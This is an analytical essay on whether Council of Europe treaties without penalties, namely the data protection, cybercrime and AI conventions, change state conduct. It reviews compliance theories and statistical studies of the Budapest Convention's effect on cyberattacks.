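# Do conventions without penalties change what states do? Evidence from the Council of Europe's cybercrime and data protection treaties, and what it implies for its AI convention

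## What the three conventions are and how states join them

The Council of Europe is an international organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law, much of it through treaties, of which it has written more than 200. Three concern digital technology: one from 1981 on personal data, one from 2001 on cybercrime, and one from 2024 on artificial intelligence (AI). States outside Europe can join all three, and none sets a penalty for a state that joins and then breaks its promises. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether such treaties change what states do. The two older conventions have a record long enough to examine. The AI Convention has none, because by October 2026 only the European Union (EU) had ratified it and it was not in force.

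The Council of Europe, often confused with the EU, produces treaties that bind only the states that choose to join them. Its members include all 27 EU states and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. They negotiate a text, and the Committee of Ministers, which consists of their foreign ministers or the ministers' deputies, adopts it. The EU, by contrast, makes law for its members, and its court can fine a member that ignores that law. The Council of Europe's court, the European Court of Human Rights, hears complaints under a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and cannot rule on breaches of the three conventions.

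### What each convention requires

The oldest is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981), known as Convention 108. It covers computerised files about people, in companies as well as in government. Each Party (a state or organisation bound by the treaty) must by law require anyone who keeps such files to collect the data fairly, use it only for specified purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and not hold it in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require. Data on race, politics, religion, health, sexual life or criminal convictions need extra safeguards. People must be able to find out what a file holds about them and to have unlawful entries corrected or erased. With narrow exceptions, a Party may not block the flow of personal data to another Party on privacy grounds alone. A state may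 depart from most of the rules for reasons such as state security or the suppression of crime, if its law provides for this and the departure is necessary in a democratic society. In 2018 the Council opened a protocol that amends the original, and the modernised text is known as Convention 108+.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) is known as the Budapest Convention, after the city where it opened for signature. It requires each Party to criminalize a list of acts, including breaking into computer systems, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, computer fraud, and producing or distributing child sexual abuse material by computer. Each Party must also give its police and prosecutors certain powers over electronic evidence of any crime, with safeguards for human rights. Parties must help one another with investigations, and each must keep a contact point open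 at all hours for urgent requests from the others.

The AI Convention is far more general. A committee of the Council drafted it between June 2022 and March 2024 (European Commission, 2025), and states began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Its principles include transparency, oversight and accountability for harm. It lists no crimes or investigative powers, and it lets Parties choose how to deal with private companies. The term "Framework Convention" in its official title signals that later instruments may fill in the detail.

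### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A state that helped to write a treaty usually begins by signing it. Under the definition used by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, signature expresses an intention to join but does not bind the state to carry out the treaty. The signatory must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. According to the Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009), a state can ratify at any time after it has signed. The United States signed the AI Convention on the day it opened and had not ratified it two years later.

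Ratification is a state's definitive consent to be bound by a convention. Some states call this step acceptance or approval. Accession has the same legal effect but requires no prior signature, and it is the usual route for a state that took no part in the negotiations.

All three conventions require five ratifications to enter into force. Convention 108 required all five to come from members of the Council of Europe, while the other two require at least three. In its explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe noted that its treaties usually need only three ratifications in total, and that the drafters wanted a slightly larger group to begin work on an international problem. Once a treaty is in force, it binds each new Party from the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a state that ratifies the Budapest Convention on 15 May becomes a Party on 1 September.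 The EU ratified the AI Convention on 15 May 2026, but the convention did not take effect on 1 September because it had too few ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification in October 2026. The convention needs four more, at least three of them from Council members.

States can also adjust what they are agreeing to. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for the state that makes it. A declaration sets out how a state understands a provision or how far it will apply it. The Budapest Convention permits reservations to only nine listed provisions. For instance, a state may reserve the right to punish damage to data only where it causes serious harm. A state must make any reservation by the time it ratifies or accedes, and can later narrow it but not widen it. The Secretary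 General of the Council may periodically ask whether the state still needs it. Declarations under the convention let a state add conditions to certain offences, such as treating unauthorised access as a crime only when the intruder has got past a security measure.

Convention 108 allows no reservations, and the AI Convention allows only one, for federal states whose constitutions leave some matters to their regions. Both are stricter about reservations than the Budapest Convention, but states can get much of the same flexibility through declarations. Under Convention 108, a state can declare that it will not apply the treaty to whole categories of files, though it then cannot insist that other Parties apply the treaty to those categories. Under the AI Convention, each Party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate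 measures", an option that leaves it a good deal of freedom. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly and Ukraine that it will take other measures, while the EU has pointed to its own AI Act.

### Who decides whether a state may join

The Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States* calls treaties of this kind "open", but a non-member that did not help write the treaty can join only if the Committee of Ministers formally invites it. The conventions differ in who can block the invitation.

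To invite a non-member state to join, Article 23 of Convention 108 requires a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers and the unanimous vote of the Council members that are Parties. On the wording alone, a Party from outside Europe has no veto. Article 37 of the Budapest Convention also requires the consent of every Party, so Japan or the United States can block an applicant just as France can. The drafters held that each Party should be able to decide which outside states it enters into treaty relations with. They considered the change small because, by custom, the Committee would rarely invite a state over any Party's objection. Article 31 of the AI Convention repeats the Budapest rule. So does the accession clause for Convention 108+, which also calls for an opinion from the treaty's own committee.

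Under two of the three conventions, non-member states that took part in the drafting can join without an invitation. For the Budapest Convention, these were Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. For the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists eleven: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Other non-member states, including China and India, must wait for an invitation, which the Committee cannot issue until the treaty is in force.

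A government asks to join by writing to the Secretary General. The Council's staff then consult the member states and the outside Parties, and the Committee decides. When Mozambique asked to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe gave these governments until 12 January 2024 to object. None did, and the invitation followed on 7 February. An invitation lapses after five years, a limit the Committee introduced in 2013, and many states take a large part of that time. The Council of Europe's *Five years validity of an invitation to sign and ratify* (2024) shows that in December 2024 Guatemala and Niger had each held an invitation to the Budapest Convention since April 2020 and had four months left to use it. Before acceding, an invited state has to make sure that its own law allows it to carry the treaty out. This condition causes part of the delay and matters a great deal for the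 evidence.

### What "sanctionless" means

A sanctionless convention is one that sets no penalty for a Party that fails to carry it out. If a Party to the Budapest Convention never makes hacking a crime, the treaty provides for no fine, suspension of membership or trade measure. Article 13 of the Budapest Convention does call for "effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions", including prison, and Article 10 of Convention 108 requires "appropriate sanctions and remedies", but these are penalties that a Party must provide for people and organisations that break its national law.

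The AI Convention contains one clause that resembles a suspension, but breaking the convention does not trigger it. Under this clause, the Conference of the Parties, a body representing all the Parties that is to follow up the treaty, may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of its founding principles, or of a non-member with which the Council has cut ties on similar grounds. Under the general law of treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention of 1969, the other Parties to a treaty may suspend it against a state in material breach if they all agree, but none of the three conventions adds any machinery for doing so. A Party can withdraw at any time, with notice of a little over three months for the Budapest and AI conventions and six for Convention 108.

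The clauses on disputes also depend on consent. Parties to the Budapest Convention that disagree about its meaning or application must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. Article 45 lists a Council committee on crime, an arbitral tribunal whose decisions would bind both sides, and the International Court of Justice as options, but only "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned", so a government that expects to lose can refuse to use them. Article 29 of the AI Convention is weaker because it names no court or tribunal. It mentions negotiation and the Conference of the Parties, whose part in a dispute is consultative and non-binding. Convention 108 has no dispute clause, but its committee may give an opinion on how the treaty applies if a Party asks for one. Under Convention 108+, the new committee would also review every Party and recommend measures to any that falls short,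 but it could not do more than recommend.

### Four levels of change

Whether a treaty like this "works" involves several questions, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's network in one country through a rented server in another. The company that owns the server overwrites its connection logs after a week. The police in the hospital's country need those logs, but a formal request for evidence through diplomatic channels will take months. The Budapest Convention provides for an order to preserve the data quickly while the formal request is processed.

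The first level of change is joining, when the country with the server accedes to the Budapest Convention and the Council records the date. The second is law. The country's parliament passes a statute letting the police order a company to keep specified data for up to ninety days, as Article 16 requires, and the government names a contact point for urgent requests. The third is practice. When the police investigating the hospital intrusion call on a Saturday night, someone answers, understands the request and gets the order to the company before the logs disappear. The fourth is the problem itself. Investigators catch more intruders, or fewer people attempt such intrusions, and hospitals are safer than they would have been without the treaty.

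Evidence gets scarcer at each level. Accession dates are public, and a lawyer can read a statute. The people who know whether a contact point answers outside office hours are mostly its foreign counterparts, and nobody can directly observe how many intrusions would have happened without the treaty.

A finding at one level does not establish the next. A state can join a convention without changing its law, sometimes for good reason. Under some constitutions the rules on mutual assistance apply without a new statute, so the absence of one need not be a breach. A state can also pass a good law and never train the police to use it, or name a contact point that does not reply. Even a busy and competent contact point would not prove that cybercrime had fallen, because offenders can move to servers in countries outside the treaty. Recorded offences may rise as the police improve, because victims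 see more point in reporting.

It is also hard to establish cause between the first two levels. Convention 108 requires a state to have its data protection law in place by the day the treaty begins to bind it, and the Council's staff consult the treaty's expert committee on every request to join. A survey that found data protection laws in nearly all the Parties would therefore show little more than that the entry condition had been applied. Some of those states presumably passed the law in order to join. Others already had one, or wanted one for their own reasons, and joined because the treaty required nothing more of them. Crediting the treaty with the second group's laws would mistake a selection effect for the treaty's influence, since those states would have had the laws anyway. The same mistake is possible with the AI Convention, because a Party that "maintains" the measures it already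 has complies fully without changing anything.

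## Why states might keep promises that nobody enforces

A government that carries out a convention has to find parliamentary time, train police, staff a contact point at night and deal with complaints from companies. If breaches carry no penalty, one might naturally expect it to do only what it would have done anyway. Lawyers and political scientists have debated this since at least the early 1990s, mostly in work on arms control, trade, pollution and human rights. Their arguments also lead to different predictions for conventions on crime and data.

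### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the most hopeful account in *On Compliance*. They start from the assumption that states tend to keep their treaties, and they call it an assumption because nobody can measure it. Anyone counting kept and broken promises would have to decide how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

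States might keep promises that nobody enforces for three reasons. Officials rarely reopen settled decisions, so they follow a treaty in force by default, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues who would rather comply. States can also stay out of treaties that do not suit them, and those that negotiate a treaty shape it into something they can live with. Finally, governments seem to feel bound by treaties, since they would hardly spend years negotiating clauses they expected everyone to ignore. The argument about negotiation applies less to states that accede later. Mozambique, for example, had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention and could only accept or reject the text.

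Chayes and Chayes blame most breaches on unclear rules, lack of capacity and the time that social change takes. Capacity matters a good deal for treaties on crime and data. Any government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide obliges it to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes a statute, regulations, inspectors and money. The Budapest Convention and Convention 108 make similar demands because they work through police forces, courts and companies. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases was signed in 1987, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the gases. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that they lacked the skills to collect the figures.

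If that explanation is right, punishment is the wrong response. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling what a rule means, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They also describe a form of pressure they call jawboning, in which the other Parties ask a government to explain a doubtful act and examine each excuse it gives. Where an excuse holds, they clarify the rule or offer help. Once the government has no excuses left, it must comply or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. For example, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, although the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. American officials raised the matter for years. Soviet officials maintained that the radar tracked objects in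 space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

Besides talking, the United States tied the radar to progress on later arms agreements. When Japan agreed in 1989 to stop importing ivory, it faced hints of American trade sanctions and a threat that members of the wildlife treaty would not hold their next conference in Kyoto. These facts, which Chayes and Chayes themselves report, fit a theory of pressure at least as well as a theory of persuasion.

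If this account is right, most Parties to a convention without penalties will comply in the end. Breaches should be most common where articles are vague or states have too few specialists, and should become rarer when outsiders pay for training and legal drafting. Chayes and Chayes make an exception for human rights treaties, which some states joined without seriously intending to comply. Convention 108 is partly a human rights treaty, because it protects privacy.

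### Why a good record can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but argue that this doesn't prove much, because the treaties may ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who has cut her district's music budget. She hears as few mistakes at its concerts as at those in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

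States choose which treaties to join, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaty was easy. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some celebrated treaties were shallow. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at a time when the United States was building none. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

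Selection effects can similarly mislead, because the states that join a treaty may be those already willing to comply. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) summarises, then disputes, some sceptics' argument that treaties "screen" but do not constrain, meaning that they separate willing states from unwilling ones without changing either.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 60 would pass a cybercrime law with or without a treaty, and 50 of these join the treaty. The other 40 would not pass one on their own. Ten of them join anyway, perhaps for prestige or foreign training, and the treaty leads four of those ten to legislate.

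| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that would legislate anyway | 50, all with a law | 10, all with a law |
| States that would not | 10, of which 4 have a law | 30, none with a law |
| Share with a law | 54 of 60 (90%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The treaty accounts for only about 7 points of the 65-point gap. Without it, 50 of the 60 members (83%) would still have had the law, so it caused four laws and raised the members' rate to 90%. It did have a marked effect on the ten reluctant states that joined, four of which passed the law because of it. A researcher could measure that effect correctly by comparing these ten with the thirty reluctant outsiders. But governments do not announce their reluctance, so statistical studies have to estimate it from other information.

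Copying biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because any parliament can borrow a convention's text without joining. Suppose that 12 of the 30 reluctant non-members do so. The treaty has then caused 16 laws instead of four, but the share of non-members with a law has risen to 22 of 40, or 55%, and the gap between members and non-members has shrunk from 65 points to 35. Even a researcher who knows which states were reluctant would reach the wrong conclusion. Four of the ten reluctant members and 12 of the 30 reluctant non-members have a law, which is 40% of each group, so the treaty appears to have had no effect.

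States outside a treaty sometimes follow its rules. Chayes and Chayes note that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, all prominent non-members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had by the early 1990s either joined it or announced that they would comply with its norms. Simply comparing members with non-members can produce both errors, and they may not cancel out.

### Matching and restraint

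Downs and colleagues argue that whether a treaty needs penalties depends on the kind of problem it addresses. In some problems, which game theorists call coordination games, each state gains by doing what the others do. For example, police in many countries can use certain powers for a foreign force only if the act under investigation is a crime in both places. If Japan already punishes unauthorised access to computers and handles requests for evidence through an agreed channel, France gains by adopting the same definition of the crime and the same channel, and would lose by dropping them. Once states have settled on a common rule, none of them gains by breaking it, so no penalty is needed to deter violations.

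Other problems tempt each state to leave the work to its neighbours. Suppose that two countries both have companies that trade in personal data. Both countries would be better off if both restrained the trade, so each scores 3 if both do and 1 if neither does. If only one does, its companies lose business to their foreign rivals, so it scores 0 and the other country scores 5. Each government does better by leaving its companies alone, whatever the other does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of what Downs and colleagues call mixed-motive games.

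Penalties can make the bargain hold if the two countries face the same choice repeatedly. A government that breaks the deal immediately gains 2, scoring 5 instead of 3. If the other side responds by withdrawing its own restraint, the cheat then scores 1 instead of 3, losing 2 in every round the retaliation lasts. People value future losses less than present gains, so suppose each round counts for 95% of the one before. The cheat then loses 1.9 from one round of retaliation, which is too little to deter it, and 3.7 from two rounds, which is enough.

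Downs and colleagues calculated how large a tariff cut two countries could sustain if both started with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each side threatens two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat to retaliate forever can support a cut of only about 37%. If neither side would retaliate, neither has a reason to keep to any cut.

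The two older conventions contain both sorts of problem. Agreeing on shared definitions of crimes and shared channels for evidence is a coordination problem, but answering a foreign request is less clearly one. Police in the country with the server have to spend time on a crime whose victims live elsewhere, and their government would benefit most if other countries answered its requests while it neglected theirs. However, a police force whose requests go unanswered can stop answering requests in return.

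Convention 108 is closer to a promise of restraint, because it limits what companies may do with personal data. It reduces the temptation to break that promise by offering a reward, the largely free flow of data between Parties. But the reward comes with membership, so a Party that passes the required law and then neglects it keeps most of the benefit. The temptation would be strongest for a state that limited its own AI developers while its rivals did not.

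States may face penalties for breaching a treaty even if its text contains none. Downs and colleagues count as enforcement any cost that follows a breach, including a trade measure that one government imposes alone or a concession that it withholds in another negotiation. Both camps therefore cite oil tankers in support of their view. From 1954 international rules limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains routinely broke them. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that a ship without the right certificate risked detention in port, which would cost its owner some $20,000 a day. Easier inspection and the risk of detention arrived together, so the case cannot show which of them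 led owners to comply.

Their argument has gaps, several of which they concede. They cannot show directly how many real problems are prisoner's dilemmas, and they call their measure of depth crude. They discount the deep American–Soviet cuts in strategic weapons around 1990, which had no provision for enforcement, because the Soviet system was collapsing. They also grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute procedures and enforcement combined.

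They predict that a convention without sanctions will attract many members and have a good compliance record because it asks little of states. They suggest that regimes with many members may tend to be shallow, and that states may have to choose between solving a problem and building a large community. Opening a convention to accession by more states encourages this trade-off.

### Reputation as a penalty

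If a treaty sets no penalty, the opinion of other governments may serve as one. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, sums up the American law professor Andrew Guzman's theory as three Rs, which are retaliation, reciprocity and reputation. It argues that none of them applies well to some treaties with many members, and notes that Guzman gives little weight to retaliation and reciprocity in that setting. Retaliation would work poorly in data protection, for example, because a government that weakened its privacy law to punish a neighbour would harm its own citizens, as well as foreigners whose governments had done nothing wrong.

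Concern for their reputation might lead states to keep promises that nobody enforces. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) assumes that governments care only about their own interests. They still have a reason to keep promises, because a state that others trust can get more in its next negotiation. In his model, each government has a rough idea of how much cost every other state will bear to keep its word. If other governments expect a trusted state to bear a cost of up to 10 and a doubtful one up to 4, they will believe a promise that costs 7 to keep only when the trusted state makes it.

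- If the promise costs 2, everyone expects both states to keep it. Neither gains any credit by doing so.
- If it costs 7, the trusted state loses standing by breaking it, and the doubtful state gains standing by keeping it.
- If it costs 15, everyone expects both to break it, and neither loses much by doing so.

Guzman's example of a worthless promise is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho agree not to invade each other. His example of an excusable breach is a state in civil war that fails to enforce an environmental rule. Reputation therefore matters when compliance is neither very easy nor very hard, and a state whose existing laws already satisfy a convention gains no reputation by complying with it.

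The model also assumes that other governments know how burdensome a promise is for a state and can see what the state does. Simmons points out that reputations are hard to establish where conduct is hard to observe, and that they matter little among states that barely deal with one another. Accessions and statutes are public, but most police work is not, so reputation should affect whether states join and legislate more than what they do in practice.

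Critics have added that a state may have separate reputations in separate fields, such as a good one in trade and a poor one on the environment. Guzman replies that this would strengthen the incentive to comply in fields where a state expects to want further agreements and weaken it in others, because its reputation in each field would depend on its conduct in that field. A government that hopes for years of help from foreign police would therefore protect its reputation in cybercrime. Guzman does not claim that reputation outweighs stronger interests, and he calls the present understanding of it primitive.

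### Pressure from inside the country

Foreign governments seldom punish a state for mistreating its own people, because the state that acts bears the burden and strangers benefit. The political scientist Beth Simmons concludes that scholars should look for enforcement within states rather than between them. The people with the most to gain live inside the country, and they can use a ratified treaty to press their government to comply.

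Simmons describes three ways that ratifying a treaty can change what a state does. Ratification can put on the government's agenda a matter that ministers would otherwise have left alone. It can change how courts reason by giving litigants and judges a new argument. It can also help people organise, which they tend to do when they value a right and think they have some chance of winning it. These effects can occur even if the government was insincere when it ratified. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the United Nations convention against torture, and later governments used it to hold him to account.

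The effect should differ between countries. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reasons that people in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question and so have little motive to campaign for them, while people in stable autocracies have a strong motive but almost no chance of success. She expects treaties to matter most in countries between these extremes, where institutions are still changing. Her survey experiment in the United States and Colombia also suggests that people who know of a treaty commitment hold their government to it.

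Colleagues asked Simmons why campaigners need a treaty when they could appeal to a constitution or a statute. She gives part of an answer in her book, where she argues that a government has a harder time defending a practice after it has explicitly and voluntarily agreed to give it up. That answer is stronger for a country whose constitution and statutes don't address the practice than for one that already has good law.

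Her account suits Convention 108 better than the Budapest Convention. A person who wants to see or correct a file has a personal stake, a right named in the convention and, in most countries, a court or regulator to complain to. The public does not campaign for the Budapest Convention's powers, such as faster preservation orders. The people who most want those powers are police and prosecutors, who already work for the government. They can still use the agenda route by telling parliament that the country cannot accede until it passes the bill. Civil liberties groups can cite the convention's human rights safeguards against a bill that goes too far.

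### Where the accounts part company

The four accounts can be partly true together. Hug and Wegmann (2014), for instance, find that regional human rights systems improve states' records when they combine strong help with strong enforcement. All four are also compatible with a high rate of legislation among members, so that rate cannot decide between them. The pattern of failures is more informative. If the laggards are mostly poor states that catch up after training, Chayes and Chayes gain support. If states carry out cheap obligations and neglect those that hurt their own industries, the evidence favours Downs and colleagues. Better conduct where foreign partners are watching would point to Guzman, and better conduct where citizens can sue would point to Simmons. For a convention without penalties, their expectations at each level of change are roughly these:

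| Account | Joining | Law | Practice | The problem itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chayes and Chayes | States join when the treaty suits their interests | Most Parties legislate, some of them late | Weak where money and skills are short, better with help | Slow improvement |
| Downs and colleagues | Wide, if the treaty asks for little | Common, but mostly laws that states wanted anyway | Good on coordination, poor on restraint | Little change where states must restrain themselves |
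| Guzman | Attractive to states that want further agreements | Some effect where the cost is moderate | Weak, because few outsiders can see it | Small effect |
| Simmons | Some states join sincerely, others for show | Strongest effect in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy | Better where people can sue and organise | Gains for rights that people claim, less for crime |

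## Statistical studies of what treaties change

To measure what a treaty changes, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done if they had not joined, usually by comparing them with states that joined later or never did. Two linked studies have tried this for the Budapest Convention, estimating its effect on cybercrime itself, which is the hardest effect to measure. A much larger literature uses this approach for treaties on trade and human rights.

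### Attacks on computers in 106 countries

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops responding. In a distributed attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once, often ones the attacker has secretly taken over. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studies such attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers in its sample forged the return addresses on their traffic at random. Victims' computers reply to the forged addresses, so anyone who monitors a large block of unused addresses will catch some of the replies. This makes the attacks easier to count, and the count doesn't depend on victims going to the police, as official crime figures do.

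By the end of 2008 the convention had taken effect in 23 of the 106 countries, at different dates. Hui and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each member with the change over the same days in countries not bound by the treaty. For example, victims per 100,000 machines might fall from 50 to 40 in a country that joins and from 50 to 45 in one that doesn't. The outsider's fall of five is taken as what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the treaty is the other five. The model also controls for permanent differences between countries, worldwide events on a particular day, a steady trend in each country, and measures of income, unemployment and the quality of government.

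Hui and colleagues estimated that the convention reduced attacks on computers in member countries by at least 11.8%. According to HKUST (2017), Hui's university in Hong Kong, that could mean 96 fewer victims per country per day. Attacks fell by as much as 68.7% in the 11 countries that joined without reservations, but did not fall in the 12 that made reservations. Attacks increased in countries outside the treaty.

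The proposed explanation is that attackers choose their targets partly by the risk of prosecution, and avoid countries whose police can get evidence preserved abroad. In support, Hui and colleagues reprint posts from a hacker forum. One contributor recommends attacking through a proxy server in another country, because the company that runs it does not have to hand over the attacker's address. Another, in Eastern Europe, describes the region's cybercrime laws as very lax and asks whether anyone has made money from extortion there. But when a third asks whether such attacks are illegal in Switzerland, someone replies, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, and most date from after the period they studied, so the posts show at most that some attackers take national borders into account.

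### Where the estimate is fragile

Some of the headline 11.8% probably reflects attacks that moved to other countries, which the method counts twice. Suppose two countries have 100 victims each. One joins the convention, and attackers move ten attacks to the other. The member now has 90 victims and the outsider 110. The method attributes this difference of 20 victims to the treaty, although the treaty has prevented none. Hui and colleagues told HKUST that deterrence would be ambiguous at best if only some countries enforced the convention.

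They tested whether attackers moved from members to non-members by measuring the share of each country's network connections that led to members. Non-members with a larger share had more victims and members with a larger share had fewer, as one would expect if attackers left well-connected members for the nearest unprotected neighbour. Connections to countries with their own cybercrime laws showed the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain if attackers just avoid places with strong law.

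The timing raises a different doubt. The published coefficients, converted into percentages, give these results:

| Comparison | Victims per internet host in member countries |
|---|---|
| 2004 only | 28% more |
| 2005 only | No clear difference |
| 2006 only | 23% fewer |
| 2007 only | 22% fewer |
| 2008 only | 34% fewer |
| First year of membership | 19% fewer |
| Second year | 24% fewer |
| Third year | 38% fewer |
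| Fourth year | 67% fewer |
| Countries bound in 2006, before and after that year | 44% fewer |

Members did worse than expected in 2004, the year the convention took effect, and clearly better only from 2006. The treaty could reasonably explain this delayed improvement, because a promise to help with foreign investigations is of little use when only a handful of countries have made it and becomes more useful with each new member. But the improvement could also come from an EU framework decision, adopted in 2005, that required EU members to punish attacks on information systems by March 2007. Many of the 23 countries belonged to the EU. The model includes a count of each country's cybercrime laws, but this would pick up only part of the decision's effect.

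The most impressive figures also come from the fewest countries. The fall of 67% describes the earliest joiners, because only states bound by the end of 2005 could reach a fourth year of membership before the data ended. The convention became binding on four states during 2006: Bosnia and Herzegovina, France, Norway and Ukraine. Hui and colleagues dropped Bosnia from that test because they did not have data for it from both before and after 2006, so the fall of 44% seems to come from three countries. The full sample contains 16,429 daily observations, but the treaty took effect only 23 times in it.

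The finding about reservations is weaker evidence than it looks that international cooperation, and not something else about the members, explains the fall in attacks. HKUST reports that one reservation stood out. Countries that limited their duty to preserve stored data for foreign police had more attacks, and the researchers infer that attackers worry about cooperation between states. But Article 29 lets a state refuse to preserve data if the act under investigation is not a crime in both countries, and only for offences outside Articles 2 to 11. Deliberately crippling a computer system is an offence under Article 5, so the reservation does not let a state refuse help with the attacks in the sample. Attackers may have misunderstood the reservation, but it seems more likely that the states that made it differed from the others in some way the model did not account for.

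Some features of the study would instead make its estimate too small. Hui and colleagues held the number of domestic cybercrime laws constant, and countries that passed more of them had fewer victims. If the convention caused some of those laws, the 11.8% estimate leaves out the part of its effect that came through them. Between 2004 and 2008, 20 of the 23 members (87%) introduced cybercrime legislation, as did 46 of the 83 other countries (55%). Selection and copying both distort that comparison, so it can't show how many of the laws the convention caused.

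### An earlier count, by country of origin

Two of the three researchers had already studied the question using data on where attacks came from. Wang and Kim's working paper *Cyber Attacks* (2009) used weekly reports on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007, collected by the Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. The reports record the country that the hostile traffic came from, which isn't always where the attacker was, since a person in one country can control a computer in another. Wang and Kim found that signing the convention was associated with a fall of 16% to 25% in attacks from the signatory.

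It is odd that signature had such an effect, because it gives the police no new powers. Ratification and entry into force, which can give them new powers, had no statistically significant effect. Wang and Kim attribute this to having fewer observations of those later steps and to the overlap between them and signature. A more serious problem is that their model compares each country with its own past, so it cannot estimate the effect of signing from countries that signed before the data began in January 2003. Most signatories had signed on the day the convention opened in November 2001. Wang and Kim's list of signature dates contains only nine countries that signed during the period they studied, and some of those may have been too small for the sample. Four of the nine (the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia) also joined the EU in 2004, which changed a great deal in their law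 and policing.

Wang and Kim did find signs of displacement, as the later paper would. After removing worldwide trends and national characteristics, they looked at whether attacks from pairs of countries rose and fell together. If one country had joined the convention and the other had not, their attacks moved together less, and sometimes in opposite directions. Wang and Kim suggest that attackers shifted their activity to countries that had not joined. They build on an earlier study by Ivan Png and colleagues, which found that American enforcement increased attacks from other countries.

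Both papers find that offenders move, but they differ on which legal step matters. Both use data that end before 2009. The evidence on displacement is still useful, because people's motives for avoiding prosecution have presumably not changed much, but the size of the effect may have changed. The convention has many more members now, which should make cooperation more valuable and leave attackers with fewer places to go. Attackers have also had almost two decades to learn ways of hiding. Neither paper covers fraud or ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data until the victim pays), where the profits may justify greater risks.

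### A review of 224 evaluations

Steven Hoffman, a law professor at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year attempt to find every statistical evaluation of a multilateral treaty, which he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies. It published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 as "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in an interview for *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

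Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects, with or without enforcement procedures. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Within these five fields, it compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and only enforcement was associated with better results.

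This is bad news for a convention without sanctions, so the meaning of "enforcement" matters. Poirier defined it as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial penalties and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. By that definition, neither the Budapest Convention nor Convention 108 has any enforcement, and their committees count as oversight, which made no difference. But under the published protocol for the research, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, "naming and shaming" would have counted as enforcement along with fines and legal penalties. That broader definition might cover a critical report by a treaty committee, and perhaps even an outside threat such as financial blacklisting. The result probably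 applies best to the narrower definition.

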